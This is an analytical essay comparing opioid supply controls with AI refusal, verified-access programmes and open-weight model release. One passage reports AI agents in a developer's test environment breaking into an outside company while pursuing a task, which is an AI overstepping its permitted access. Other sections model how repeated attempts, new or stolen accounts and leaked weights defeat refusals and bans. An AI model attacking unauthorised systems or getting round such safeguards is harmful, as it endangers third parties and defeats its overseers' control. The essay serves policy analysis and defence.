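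The sales figures are convincing evidence that many people did not need heroin to replace OxyContin. The finding on heroin is weaker. Places with a lot of OxyContin misuse usually had a lot of generic oxycodone misuse too, which makes their effects hard to separate, and neither had a statistically significant effect on heroin deaths in the main year-by-year analysis. Nobody had surveyed misuse of generic oxycodone, so Zhang and Guth used reported misuse of Percocet and two similar brands, reasonably guessing that users call many oxycodone pills "Percs". OxyContin misuse did predict heroin deaths when they used a more recent measure of it and compared whole states, but they consider that comparison unfair because they had no equally recent measure for generics.

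Powell and Pacula's results partly address the challenge. They controlled for misuse of all pain relievers, which includes generic oxycodone, and found that only OxyContin misuse predicted the later rise in deaths. If generics had been the cause, general misuse should have predicted the rise too. But the general measure also counts hydrocodone and other drugs, so it could hide an effect specific to generic oxycodone.

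Survey evidence points towards less switching to heroin. Wolff, Dowd and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of the abuse-deterrent reformulation of extended-release OxyContin*, used survey answers from 81,400 adults who had misused some pain reliever before the reformulation. They compared those who had misused OxyContin with those who had misused only other pills. After the reformulation, the odds of misusing any pain reliever fell by 21 percent more in the OxyContin group, and the odds of starting heroin fell by 58 percent more. Changes in heroin use and addiction did not differ significantly between the groups.

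These results are hard to reconcile with a mass move from OxyContin to heroin, but a household survey is poorly suited to detecting one. It misses many people who are homeless or in jail, and the people it reaches underreport heroin use. Addiction to pain relievers did not fall significantly, so the people who gave up pills may mostly have been light users. If a fairly small number of heavy users switched to heroin, many of them could die without much effect on the survey's results.

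The reformulation probably did push some people to heroin, but attributing 80 percent of the national increase to it seems too high, because so much oxycodone remained easy to misuse. This dispute matters less for the third premise than it first appears. Alpert, Evans, Zhang and their colleagues disagree about what people switched to when OxyContin became harder to misuse, but none found a clear national fall in overdose deaths.

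### Heroin after limits on access

The reformulation did not restrict access to OxyContin, but evidence from Florida suggests that restricting access can also lead people to substitute heroin. Evans and colleagues identified the other states that Florida's pill mills had supplied by using the home addresses of patients treated for opioid problems in Florida hospitals. Between August 2010 and the end of 2014, heroin deaths rose 4.5-fold in the states that had relied on Florida and 3.5-fold in the rest. In the first group, the clearest turning point was October 2011, just after all of Florida's new laws had taken effect.

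Evans and colleagues conclude that the crackdown explains at most a quarter of the increase in heroin deaths in those states, and they did not find an effect in every test. *Behavioral Responses to Supply-Side Drug Policy During the Opioid Epidemic* (Balestra, Liebert and colleagues, 2021) found a larger problem with prescription databases, because long-term users moved to heroin and the resulting overdoses offset the reduction in harm from pills.

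The triplicate states, where fewer people had started on OxyContin in the first place, remain the main counterexample.

### Dependent users and people who never started

Unlike adults, twelfth graders used less heroin as their misuse of pills fell. The University of Michigan reported a similar decline in heroin use among eighth graders, from 1.6 percent in 1996 to 0.3 percent in 2016. Lloyd Johnston, who then led the university's survey, said that heroin use and misuse of prescription opioids had declined "largely in parallel", though he acknowledged that some students had surely switched from pills to heroin.

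Dependence is the most likely reason for the difference. An adult who is dependent on OxyContin needs another opioid to avoid withdrawal, and heroin was cheap and, in much of the country, easy to find. A sixteen-year-old who never took a pill has no withdrawal to relieve and so doesn't need heroin as a substitute. Most pupils who misused opioids did so only occasionally, so they were much closer to the sixteen-year-old's situation than to the dependent adult's.

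The survey could still miss some switching. It leaves out dropouts, who are more likely to be dependent, and a pupil who misused pills at 17 may turn to heroin at 22, when they are too old for the twelfth-grade sample. Even so, if teenagers who lost access to pills had commonly switched to heroin, the survey should have shown some increase in heroin use, because it covers more than 90 percent of the age group.

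The best defence of the reformulation rests on the same distinction. Abby Alpert told the American Economic Association that the new tablet might still bring benefits later by reducing how many people start misusing opioids. Powell and Pacula checked addiction treatment records and found that first admissions for heroin rose faster in the states most affected by the reformulation. If fewer people were becoming dependent, fewer should have been entering treatment for the first time, especially in those states.

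That is discouraging, but it may have been too early to tell. People often use opioids for years before they seek treatment, and someone who was 15 when the tablet changed was only 22 in 2017. More people may also have started using opioids through the growing illegal market than the new tablet kept from starting. Evans and colleagues expected little benefit even in the long run, roughly estimating that the reformulation might eventually prevent about 120 opioid and heroin deaths a year.

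### When switching cancels the gain

A simple rule shows how much switching a measure can tolerate. Suppose it stops N people from misusing a drug that would have done each of them an amount of harm h. A share s of them move to a substitute that is r times as harmful, and the rest stop altogether. The change in total harm is

sNrh − Nh = Nh(sr − 1).

The measure reduces harm only if s × r is below 1, where s is the share of people who switch to a substitute and r is how harmful the substitute is relative to the original drug. If the substitute is five times as harmful, the measure no longer reduces harm once 20 percent of people switch.

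Estimates from Evans and colleagues allow a rough test. Each year, about 0.15 percent of people who use pain pills recreationally die of an opioid overdose, compared with 0.5 percent of people who use heroin, which makes r about 3.3 and the break-even share 30 percent. They also estimate that no more than 10 percent of recreational pill users move to heroin in a year. Even with s at 10 percent, s × r is only 0.33, so deaths should have fallen.

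But people who give up pills can turn to heroin later. Suppose 10 percent of those who had not yet switched to heroin did so each year and stayed on it. After three years, 27 percent would have switched and s × r would be 0.9. After four years, 34 percent would have switched and s × r would be about 1.15. A measure could therefore look successful in its first year and be doing net harm by its fourth. This is a pessimistic case, not an estimate of what happened, because 10 percent is an upper limit.

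Heavy users may switch much faster than that. Evans and colleagues cite a survey of 244 people who had entered treatment for OxyContin misuse. About a third said they had switched drugs in response to the new tablet, and about 70 percent of those had switched to heroin. That is 23 percent of everyone surveyed, which would be enough to cancel the gain if r were 5.

The OxyContin record casts doubt on most of the rule's assumptions. The rule assumes, for example, that everyone who does not move to the worse drug stops completely, but Zhang and Guth found that more than half of the lost OxyContin sales went to other oxycodone, which is about as harmful. If a share g of people move to an equally harmful drug, the condition becomes g + sr < 1, and much less switching to the worse drug is enough to cancel the gain.

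| Harm of the worse substitute (r) | Break-even share if everyone else stops | Break-even share if 60% move to an equally harmful drug |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 20% |
| 3.3 | 30% | 12% |
| 5 | 20% | 8% |
| 10 | 10% | 4% |

The rule also assumes that everyone starts at the same risk. The heaviest users are probably the most likely to switch, and they were already in the most danger. If the people who switched had been at twice the average risk, and heroin multiplied their own risk by five, the gain would be canceled if 10 percent switched.

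It also holds r constant, even though fentanyl made illegal opioids much deadlier after 2013. At a switching rate of 15 percent, a measure reduces harm if r is 5 but increases it if r rises to 10. And it counts only the people the measure deterred. Leaving out people who die from fentanyl in cocaine makes the measure look better than it is. It also omits patients left in pain, who would matter more in judging a limit on prescribing than in judging a new tablet.

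The calculation should also include people who never start misusing the drug because of the measure. Hardly any of them would go looking for heroin, so their s is close to zero. As a measure remains in place, they make up a growing share of everyone it has kept from misusing the drug, so the average s should fall. It will fall more slowly if more people were already dependent when the measure began, which is another reason to expect more from early restriction than from late restriction.

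### The fall in deaths since 2023

Total overdose deaths peaked at 107,941 in 2022, according to Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction*. Deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, peaked at 76,000 in 2023, after growing more than 25-fold in 15 years. The annual rate then fell by over a third by the end of 2024.

In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Science, 2026), Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues propose that illegal fentanyl became scarcer. Traffickers don't publish sales figures, so the researchers combined US and Canadian government data with discussions among drug users on Reddit. They conclude that the trade suffered a major disruption, possibly because of action by the Chinese government. Chinese companies have been an important source of precursors, the chemicals from which traffickers make fentanyl. Bloomberg's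 *US Overdose Deaths Drop as Fentanyl Supply Weakens, Study Finds* (2026) reports that fentanyl became harder to get and less potent, and that the disruption affected all of North America.

The main rival explanations for the fall in overdose deaths are that more people received treatment, that naloxone reached more of those who overdosed, and that people learned to use drugs in less dangerous ways. Filter, a magazine that favours harm reduction, also mentions the possibility that many of the people at highest risk had already died. *Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Led to Drop in Opioid Overdose Deaths*, from the University of Maryland, where the study began, presents the fentanyl shortage as a more likely cause than American treatment or prevention.

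The supply explanation better fits how sudden the change was. Treatment and naloxone had been spreading for years, and the loss of the most vulnerable users was also gradual, so any of these should have slowed the rise in deaths before reversing it. None of them would make fentanyl weaker. But weaker fentanyl and wider use of naloxone could easily have saved lives together. In a June 2026 commentary published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, a writer who had earlier credited naloxone, harm reduction and more careful drug use accepts that a temporary shortage may also have contributed. A discussion forum is a rough guide to a national drug market, and the researchers are tentative about China's part in the shortage.

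If there was a fentanyl supply shock, restricting supply can reduce deaths even among people who are already dependent. People who lost access to OxyContin in 2010 could turn to something more dangerous. Fentanyl was already the most dangerous opioid in wide use, so most of the alternatives were less deadly. In the break-even rule, a substitute less harmful than the original has an r below 1, and because s can't exceed 1, harm then falls even if everybody switches. The benefit would last only as long as the shortage, or until sellers replaced fentanyl with something as deadly.

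## Refusal and access restriction in AI systems

The fourth premise, that restricting access to AI is the same kind of measure as restricting the supply of opioids, is broadly true of hosted models. Some AI companies now check who their customers are before giving them access to the riskiest capabilities, much as a doctor decides who should get a controlled drug. But in many of these programmes, approved customers get a similar model that refuses fewer requests, so the restriction can be no stronger than the model's refusals to everyone else.

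### How models refuse

Developers build refusal in layers. During training, they reward a model for giving answers that people prefer and for declining requests that the developers want refused. Many then add filters called classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. Some researchers also try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model altogether, a method called unlearning. This is hard to do without damaging the model's other abilities, and it also takes the knowledge away from legitimate users.

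*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes a test that gives a rough idea of how much training and filters each contribute to refusals. OpenAI measured how often its models answered requests for help with advanced hacking tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5 percent of them with its filters on and 2.0 percent with the filters off, so training accounted for nearly all the refusals. A related model trained to refuse less completed 95.0 percent. The filters may be more useful against someone who actively tries to get round the training instead of just asking.

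Neither layer has reliable information about who is asking. A model can consider what users say about themselves, but users can lie. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, concludes that however strict the developer makes the model, it will refuse some honest people and help some dangerous ones.

### How reliably models refuse

The most careful models now refuse nearly all plainly dangerous questions about biology, but others refuse very few. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports results for 52 models from 10 developers. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 questions by hand and sorted them into three sets:

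- 249 questions about the most dangerous information, which models should refuse to everyone.
- 149 questions about research that could be misused, which models should refuse to the public but answer for verified researchers.
- 144 harmless questions, some of them close to dangerous topics, which models should always answer.

On the first two sets, refusal rates ranged from under 10 percent to almost 100 percent. Many of the models that rarely refused were older or smaller. On the harmless set, almost every model answered almost every question, and the lowest score was 75 percent. The more cautious models made most of their mistakes on questions close to a dangerous topic, so a developer can apparently make a model much safer without making it useless to biology students.

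These results show how models respond to direct questions in English. SecureBio has not yet tested how well the refusals hold up when people try to bypass them. Its scoring also treats every user as a member of the public. The 149 questions in the middle set make up 37 percent of those a model should refuse on this test, and a model that refused all of them would get a perfect score while withholding answers from researchers who should have them.

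Refusal rates can also change quickly. During the roughly three months in which SecureBio was finishing its study, refusals by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose by almost 30 percent after Google added a filter. Refusals by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20 fell, and those by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed. While a drug company must get a new tablet approved before selling it, an AI company can strengthen or weaken its safeguards overnight in ways its customers may not notice.

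Government testers have studied deliberate evasion, which is a harder problem. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave early versions of its filters to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Their staff found a range of weaknesses before and after Anthropic released the models, and Anthropic used the findings to strengthen the filters. Those tests covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which Anthropic has since replaced, so the results are weak evidence of how often evasion would succeed today. But in June 2026 Anthropic was still restricting access to its best hacking model because it thought that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release the model to everyone.

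### How access restriction works

In 2022 the researcher Toby Shevlane gave the name "structured access" to hosting a model and setting conditions on its use instead of publishing it. Shevlane focused mainly on the choice between publishing and hosting. Later proposals cover in more detail how a host should treat different users.

Wybitul's scheme is the most general. The host sorts the model's outputs into risk categories, such as advanced virology, and checks whether the user has the credentials each category requires. Users can ask ordinary questions without verification, but must prove they belong to a suitable institution to get answers to high-risk ones. The model still refuses clearly harmful requests from anyone.

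Wybitul's proposal still requires a classifier to identify that an answer concerns advanced virology. But recognising a topic should be easier than recognising an intention, which often isn't evident in the text. Wybitul also suggests training a small part of the model to hold the sensitive knowledge, so that the host can tell when the model uses it. Nobody had tested this on a large model when Wybitul proposed it.

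*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) works out the steps for biology, using banks' checks on their customers as a model. It favors checking people over checking content because nobody can yet reliably predict from a newly designed protein's sequence whether it will be dangerous, and comparing it with known pathogens will miss a truly new threat.

Under this scheme, a researcher applies through a university, company or other institution. The institution confirms the researcher's identity, role and purpose, and accepts responsibility for vouching for them. The host decides which institutions to trust and turns away anyone who is on a government sanctions list or has been convicted of a biological weapons offence. Researchers without an institution can ask one to sponsor them.

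The strictness of the check depends on the tool. A small protein model might be open to most institutions, while a model that can design whole genomes might be open only to those with a strong record of oversight. Carter, who interviewed more than 20 experts for *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), also recommends tiers based on risk. She gives equal weight to the principle that security should not come at the expense of fair access. She asks platforms to apply open and consistent criteria, and funders to offer cheap or free computing to developers who manage access properly.

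Monitoring continues after approval. In one example from Feldman and colleagues, two users generate sequences that resemble parts of a virus. One has declared that they are developing an influenza vaccine, so a reviewer lets the work continue. The other has said they study mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, and must explain why they generated the sequences. The host also looks for patterns over weeks or months, because a careful misuser may never make one obviously suspicious request.

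If a reviewer finds misuse, the host withdraws access. An institution that repeatedly vouches for the wrong people can lose access for all its staff. Feldman and colleagues also want hosts to share lists of the people they ban, because someone banned by one could otherwise open an account with another.

They admit that a hostile government could set up a fake institution and that a real scientist could misuse their credentials. The scheme also cannot control open-weight models. Their comparison with banking is better evidence that very large numbers of customers can be checked than that the checks prevent much crime.

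### The programmes in force

Companies have moved faster on hacking than on biology. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced the company's programme in February. By May it had three levels, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates with the same kind of request. When a user asked for working code to demonstrate a published software flaw, the ordinary GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer help, such as a tool for finding affected software. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 wrote the code but would not run it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, wrote the code and ran it against a live system.

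Since August, OpenAI has offered two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Anthropic began in April with Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released to the public. That summer Anthropic announced an expansion, reported in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026). In October it merged Glasswing with the Cyber Verification Program, a separate scheme for vetted security workers, and created three tiers.

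| Tier | Who can apply | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations doing authorised defensive work | General models without the added hacking filters |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Teams whose authorised work includes finding new flaws or staging attacks | Models that OpenAI trained for this work |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals such as independent researchers | Security monitoring and analysis of flaws |
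| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Simulated attacks, but not tasks that could cause damage on a large scale |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | A few organisations that test critical infrastructure | Tests of safeguards on power grids, air traffic, bank transfers and similar systems |

*앤트로픽, AI 보안검증 확대⋯전력망·금융망까지* (정, 2026), a Korean news report, is the source for what Anthropic's tiers permit, and Anthropic is the source for who can apply. Glasswing members moved straight into the highest tier, but Anthropic and the US government jointly vet new applicants for it. Everyone else gets models with what Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls conservative safeguards, which block most security work.

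Besides requiring proof of identity, OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation, skills and intended work. It warns that buying a contract doesn't guarantee access to the most permissive model. Users must have permission to test any system they target. Since September 2026, OpenAI has also required individual members to protect their accounts with physical security keys, which makes it harder for a thief to use an approved account.

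Google appears to have taken a similar approach. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that in September Google offered Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders before other users.

Access has widened quickly since spring. In April only Glasswing's members could use a Mythos model for security work. By October individuals could apply for a tier that included one, though with tighter safeguards than those for organisations in higher tiers. OpenAI at first barred approved customers from passing access on to their own clients, but now allows approved partners to build the models into security products and services. This puts another business between OpenAI and the user, as a distributor stands between a drug manufacturer and a pharmacy, and adds another point at which the capability could reach unapproved users.

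OpenAI still limits initial access to its strongest models. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that only a small number of approved customers could use GPT-6 Cyber when it launched in November, because of fears that it could greatly strengthen cyberattacks if misused. Riley adds that OpenAI planned to give all Daybreak Red customers access within weeks.

Prescribing rules are meant to last as long as the drug is dangerous, while these programmes seem meant more to give defenders a head start. OpenAI describes its aim as getting strong models to trusted defenders before attackers can use such tools on a large scale. That is a sensible use of a few months, but a programme can achieve this without keeping the capability from misusers for long.

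### Evidence of effect

The best evidence so far is of benefits to approved users. Anthropic's partners found more than 129,000 software flaws between April and July, 33,000 of them high-risk, according to 정. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) also puts the total above 100,000. An early project with GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, and Riley reports that Mozilla, its maker, has already fixed many of them.

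Finding a flaw makes people safer only after someone repairs it. In October Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk of cyberattack enough, even though finding flaws had become easier than ever. These counts also don't measure how many attacks the restrictions prevented. They are more like a count of patients whose pain a drug relieved than a count of overdoses that prescribing rules averted.

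Checking customers also can't remove the danger of a model attacking systems during its developer's own tests. In July, AI agents in OpenAI's test environment broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing a task OpenAI had set them. No outsider had obtained access. OpenAI then trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only the systems a user has authorised. In a test with tempting targets nearby, the model attacked one of them in 0.07 percent of runs, compared with 5.51 percent for its predecessor. After OpenAI added safety instructions, it attacked none. This safeguard limits the model's own conduct, and a pill has no obvious equivalent.

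### Which opioid measure each one resembles

| Opioid measure | AI counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse-deterrent formulation | Refusal | A company can change refusals overnight and vary them by user |
| Prescribing | Verified access | The company that sells the service also chooses the users |
| Prescription monitoring database | Shared list of banned accounts | States already run the databases, while the list for biology is a proposal |
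| Criminal penalties | Criminal penalties | Both act on demand, but an AI misuser usually means to harm someone else |

Identity checks can make the penalties more effective. Anonymous users have little reason to fear prosecution, but users who have given a passport or an employer's name know that the police could find them.

In some ways verified access is closer to DEA registration than to prescribing. An approved security tester gets standing permission for a type of work and can make thousands of requests, just as a registered doctor can write thousands of prescriptions, whereas a prescription gives one patient a fixed quantity of one drug. The weaknesses of registration are therefore relevant, including the DEA's practice of letting a computer approve renewals without human review.

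The 2010 reformulation of OxyContin is the opioid measure whose effect researchers have isolated best, because Purdue changed a single product on a known date. Its counterpart in the table is refusal, so it is a mistake to cite the fall in OxyContin misuse after 2010 as evidence for vetting AI customers.

The main lesson of OxyContin's reformulation for AI is that people may turn to substitutes. They may try another model when one refuses their request or a company denies them access, just as some OxyContin users switched to other oxycodone or to heroin. The estimated size of the effect for opioids does not carry over to AI.

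The evidence is more favourable for the opioid measures that most resemble restricting access to AI, but it is harder to apply. Triplicate prescription forms seem to have worked largely by discouraging Purdue's marketing, and compulsory database checks reduced doctor shopping without a clear effect on poisonings. These results give some support to checking users and sharing records, but they are not direct evidence about AI.

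How closely restricting an AI model resembles prescribing a drug also depends on what the company withholds. In May, OpenAI wrote that it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, and did not intend it to be much more capable than the ordinary GPT-5.5. Someone who got past the ordinary model's refusals would therefore have gained most of what the restricted tier offered, without any identity check. Mythos Preview was much more like a controlled drug, because Anthropic gave it only to Glasswing's members and outsiders had no version of it to try.

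GPT-6 Cyber falls between the two. OpenAI reports that it beats GPT-6 Astra, the general model it comes from, on most hacking tasks. Irregular, an AI security lab, found them broadly comparable except on long, multi-step tasks.

### Why refusal and access limits work better together

A small failure rate becomes a large one if people can keep trying. Suppose each attempt to get a harmful answer succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

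1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 0.5 percent, someone who makes 500 attempts succeeds at least once 92 percent of the time. If the provider bans them after 10 attempts, the chance is about 5 percent. The next table compares these figures with those for a model whose refusals fail a tenth as often.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 500 attempts | 10 attempts, then a ban |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 92% | 5% |
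| 0.05% | 22% | 0.5% |

In this example, a ban helps more than a tenfold improvement in refusals does, and the two together work far better than either alone. A ban is effective only if refusals are already reasonably good, because if half of all attempts succeeded, ten attempts would almost always be enough for one to succeed.

The calculation so far assumes that a banned person stays away. Suppose instead that they manage to get a new account with probability q after each ban, and get another 10 attempts each time. If a is the chance of success on one account (4.9 percent here), their overall chance is

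a / (1 − q(1 − a)).

| Chance of getting a new account after each ban | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 99% | 84% |

With free, anonymous accounts, q is close to 1 and a ban is mostly a nuisance. Identity verification lowers q because a person has only one real identity, although they can steal or borrow someone else's. A list shared across companies lowers q further.

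Real attempts are not independent. A person who learns from each failure has a better chance of success than the formula predicts, and one who repeats the same hopeless request has a worse one. The formula also covers only one person. If 100 people each had a 5 percent chance, at least one would succeed about 99 percent of the time. That risk might be tolerable for petty fraud, but not for a weapon that could kill thousands.

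Repetition can also help the provider, because many harmful projects need more than one answer. If monitoring had a 5 percent chance of catching each harmful request, someone who needed 50 answers would have a 92 percent chance of being caught before finishing. Harm that takes a single good answer is much harder to stop this way.

A strict ban after ten flags would also block honest users. If filters wrongly flagged 1 percent of a security tester's requests, the tester would reach ten flags after about 1,000 requests, which a busy team might make in a few days. Feldman and colleagues therefore want a person to review each case before anyone loses access.

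### Costs to legitimate users

**Privacy.** Monitoring requires records of what people ask. Anthropic told applicants to an earlier version of its programme that they had to let it retain their data. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the arrangement as closer surveillance in exchange for unfiltered models. The records could be sensitive, since a security tester may have to describe flaws that a client hasn't fixed yet, and anyone who stole the records could use them to choose targets.

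Defenders of verification can reply that most people never need the restricted capabilities and so never have to give up this privacy. That is a good answer for the general public, but it is less help to a tester who cannot do the job without the restricted model. Wybitul also suggests that outside firms could do the identity checks, which might spare AI companies from holding so many personal documents.

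Institutional vouching favours people who belong to well-known institutions. An independent biologist might find no sponsor, and a small foreign university might not be on the host's list. Anthropic lets individuals apply only for its lowest tier. The US government helps vet applicants for the highest tier, which could put off foreign applicants, although Anthropic planned from the start of the expansion to include overseas organisations.

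Companies have responded mostly with subsidies. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support in the United States and abroad. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* offers $35 million in credits for open-source security. Subsidies help people who qualify for access but can't pay for it. People who can pay but have nobody to vouch for them would benefit more from NTI's proposal for open and consistently applied criteria, since subsidies don't help them.

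A private company that decides which researchers get the best tools may favour its customers, its partners or its own reputation. OpenAI's criteria include how much an applicant could strengthen the wider security field. That is reasonable if defenders are to come first, but it leaves a lot of room for judgement. Competition also puts pressure on companies to restrict access less, because a company that turns people away may lose them to a less strict rival.

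Outside checks could reduce both dangers. Feldman and colleagues suggest that US agencies could set common standards or make research funding conditional on proper vetting, and that the government might eventually vet users of the riskiest models itself. They leave the details of appeals to each host, which seems a mistake, since researchers most need an appeal when the host has wrongly rejected them.

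Restricting an AI capability may prevent more good use than bad. Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell call this problem the misuse-use trade-off in a 2023 paper on when to restrict AI capabilities. They think restrictions are justified when the possible harm is great, other measures are not enough, and the restriction can be aimed at misuse.

Vetting can improve this trade-off compared with refusing everyone. If 1,000 people want a capability and 10 of them would misuse it, refusing them all stops the 10 misusers but also turns away 990 legitimate users. A check that admits 90 percent of the legitimate users and 10 percent of the misusers stops nine misusers and turns away 99 legitimate users. This is better than open access if one misuser does more than 11 times as much harm as one legitimate user does good.

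That condition is easy to meet for a capability that could help shut down a power grid, but probably not for ordinary programming help. Checking every user who wants programming help would mostly burden people who had done nothing wrong, as blanket limits on prescribing burdened some patients in pain.

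## Why copying weakens control of supply

The fifth premise, that the conditions behind opioid control also hold for AI, is true of hosted models but mostly false of open-weight models. A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor and stop any use of it, which no drug manufacturer can do with a pill. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and restricting other models then only delays the spread of the capability. By most measures in 2026, the delay is about three to seven months.

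### The conditions that opioid controls relied on

Where limits on prescription opioids worked, they relied on five facts about pills.

| Fact about pills | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| A pill is gone once someone takes it | Each answer needs a new request, though users can copy the answers | One download gives unlimited use |
| A factory has to make each one | Each answer takes time on the provider's computers | Copying costs almost nothing, but running the model takes hardware |
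| The makers are few and licensed | Few leading makers, no licence | Few leading makers, no licence, and one is enough to supply everyone |
| They cross borders as physical goods | The provider can block customers or whole countries | They cross borders as files |
| Regulators can cut the supply later | The provider can withdraw the model in a day | Nobody can recall the copies |

People use up opioid pills, so the market needs constant resupply, and a cut in production soon reaches users. Even illegal fentanyl depends on a steady flow of precursor chemicals. But someone who has downloaded an AI model's weights needs no resupply and can keep using them even if the developer takes them off the internet.

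Once a patient takes a bottle of pills home, neither the doctor nor the pharmacist can see who swallows them. A hosted model is easier to control in this respect, because every request goes through the provider. But users keep the model's answers, and if an answer is a working program for attacking a computer system, they can pass it on like any other file.

Production quotas work because every tablet takes raw drug and factory time. A company that hosts an AI model can likewise cap how much each customer uses it. With open weights, only the first copy of the model is expensive. Running a large model takes costly hardware, but people can rent that hardware. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the cost of one long simulated attack on a company network. At advertised prices, it was about $85 with either of two closed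 Claude models, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models from China.

A drug maker that ignored its quota could still sell only what its factories produced, but an AI developer that published a dangerous model despite a rule against it could supply the whole world with one upload. American law would not bind a developer in China, and the United States doesn't license its own AI developers the way the DEA registers drug makers. A voluntary White House scheme reviews some closed models for their hacking ability, but it reportedly does not cover open ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

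A government can quickly cut off access to a hosted model. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most advanced models. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It also asked Amazon's cloud service, which offered the models too, to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. About two weeks later, the government relaxed the controls and Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026).

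No drug regulator could recall a product that fast, let alone return it to the market. But the order covered only foreigners, and Americans lost access too, presumably because Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were American. A provider that has verified its customers could obey such an order without cutting off everyone else.

Open weights do not meet this last condition at all. UK AISI points out that a developer that publishes the weights permanently loses the ability to detect misuse, improve safeguards, control access or withdraw the model.

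### Leaked copies and misused accounts

Suppose a developer gives copies of a dangerous model to n organisations, and each leaks its copy with probability p, independently of the others. The formula for repeated attempts to get past a refusal applies here too, so the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

The table compares the copies with pills, using a p of 1 percent. For the pills, it assumes that each of n pharmacies holds an equal stock and has the same 1 percent chance of losing all of it.

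| Number of holders | Chance that at least one copy leaks | Average share of the pills lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 40 | 33% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 1% |

If about ten of 1,000 pharmacies lost their stock, 99 percent of the pills would still be under control. But one leaked copy of a model can supply everyone who wants it, so if about ten of 1,000 holders leaked their copies, the care taken by the other 990 would make no difference. Keeping the chance of any leak among 1,000 holders below 5 percent would require each holder's chance of a leak to be about one in 20,000 or lower.

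Real leaks are not independent. If all the holders use the same flawed security software, their leaks will tend to happen together, and the chance of at least one is lower than the formula gives. But the chance grows over time. If the 1 percent is a yearly risk, the formula gives 40 holders an 87 percent chance of at least one leak within five years.

Customers approved under schemes like Glasswing hold accounts rather than copies of the model, so a breach does much less damage than a leaked copy would. Suppose 1 percent of 1,000 accounts are stolen and the provider closes each after 30 days. That allows about 300 days of misuse in total, and faster detection would reduce it. Whoever holds a leaked copy can misuse it indefinitely without the developer seeing, remove its refusals, and pass it on. The difference matters less for a harm that needs only one good answer, since a stolen account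 might provide that within an hour.

A hosted model can also leak. The developer and any cloud companies that run it all store the weights, so n is never zero.

### How far behind open models are

The lag between closed and open models is roughly how long a restriction on a closed model can keep its abilities from the public. Researchers usually measure it by finding when a closed model first matched the score of the best open-weight model. Raschka (2026) did this on 3 December in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using a general index of ability. The research group Epoch AI uses its own general index and has a separate one for hacking. Barry used the hacking index in October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. UK AISI tested hacking directly in mid-2026.

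| What was measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
| General ability (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo (US) | 177 days |
| General ability, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | The best at each time | 4 months |
| Hacking (Barry) | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6–7 months |
| Hacking (UK AISI) | GLM-5.2 (China) | 4–7 months |

The lag grows between releases and shrinks when a new open model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights appeared on 4 November, and the lag had grown to 93 days by December because no better open model had come out. It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking overall. UK AISI found that the lag on hacking, which was 6 to 10 months during most of 2025, had narrowed. But Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* puts the general lag at about three months in October 2025, slightly less than in 2026.

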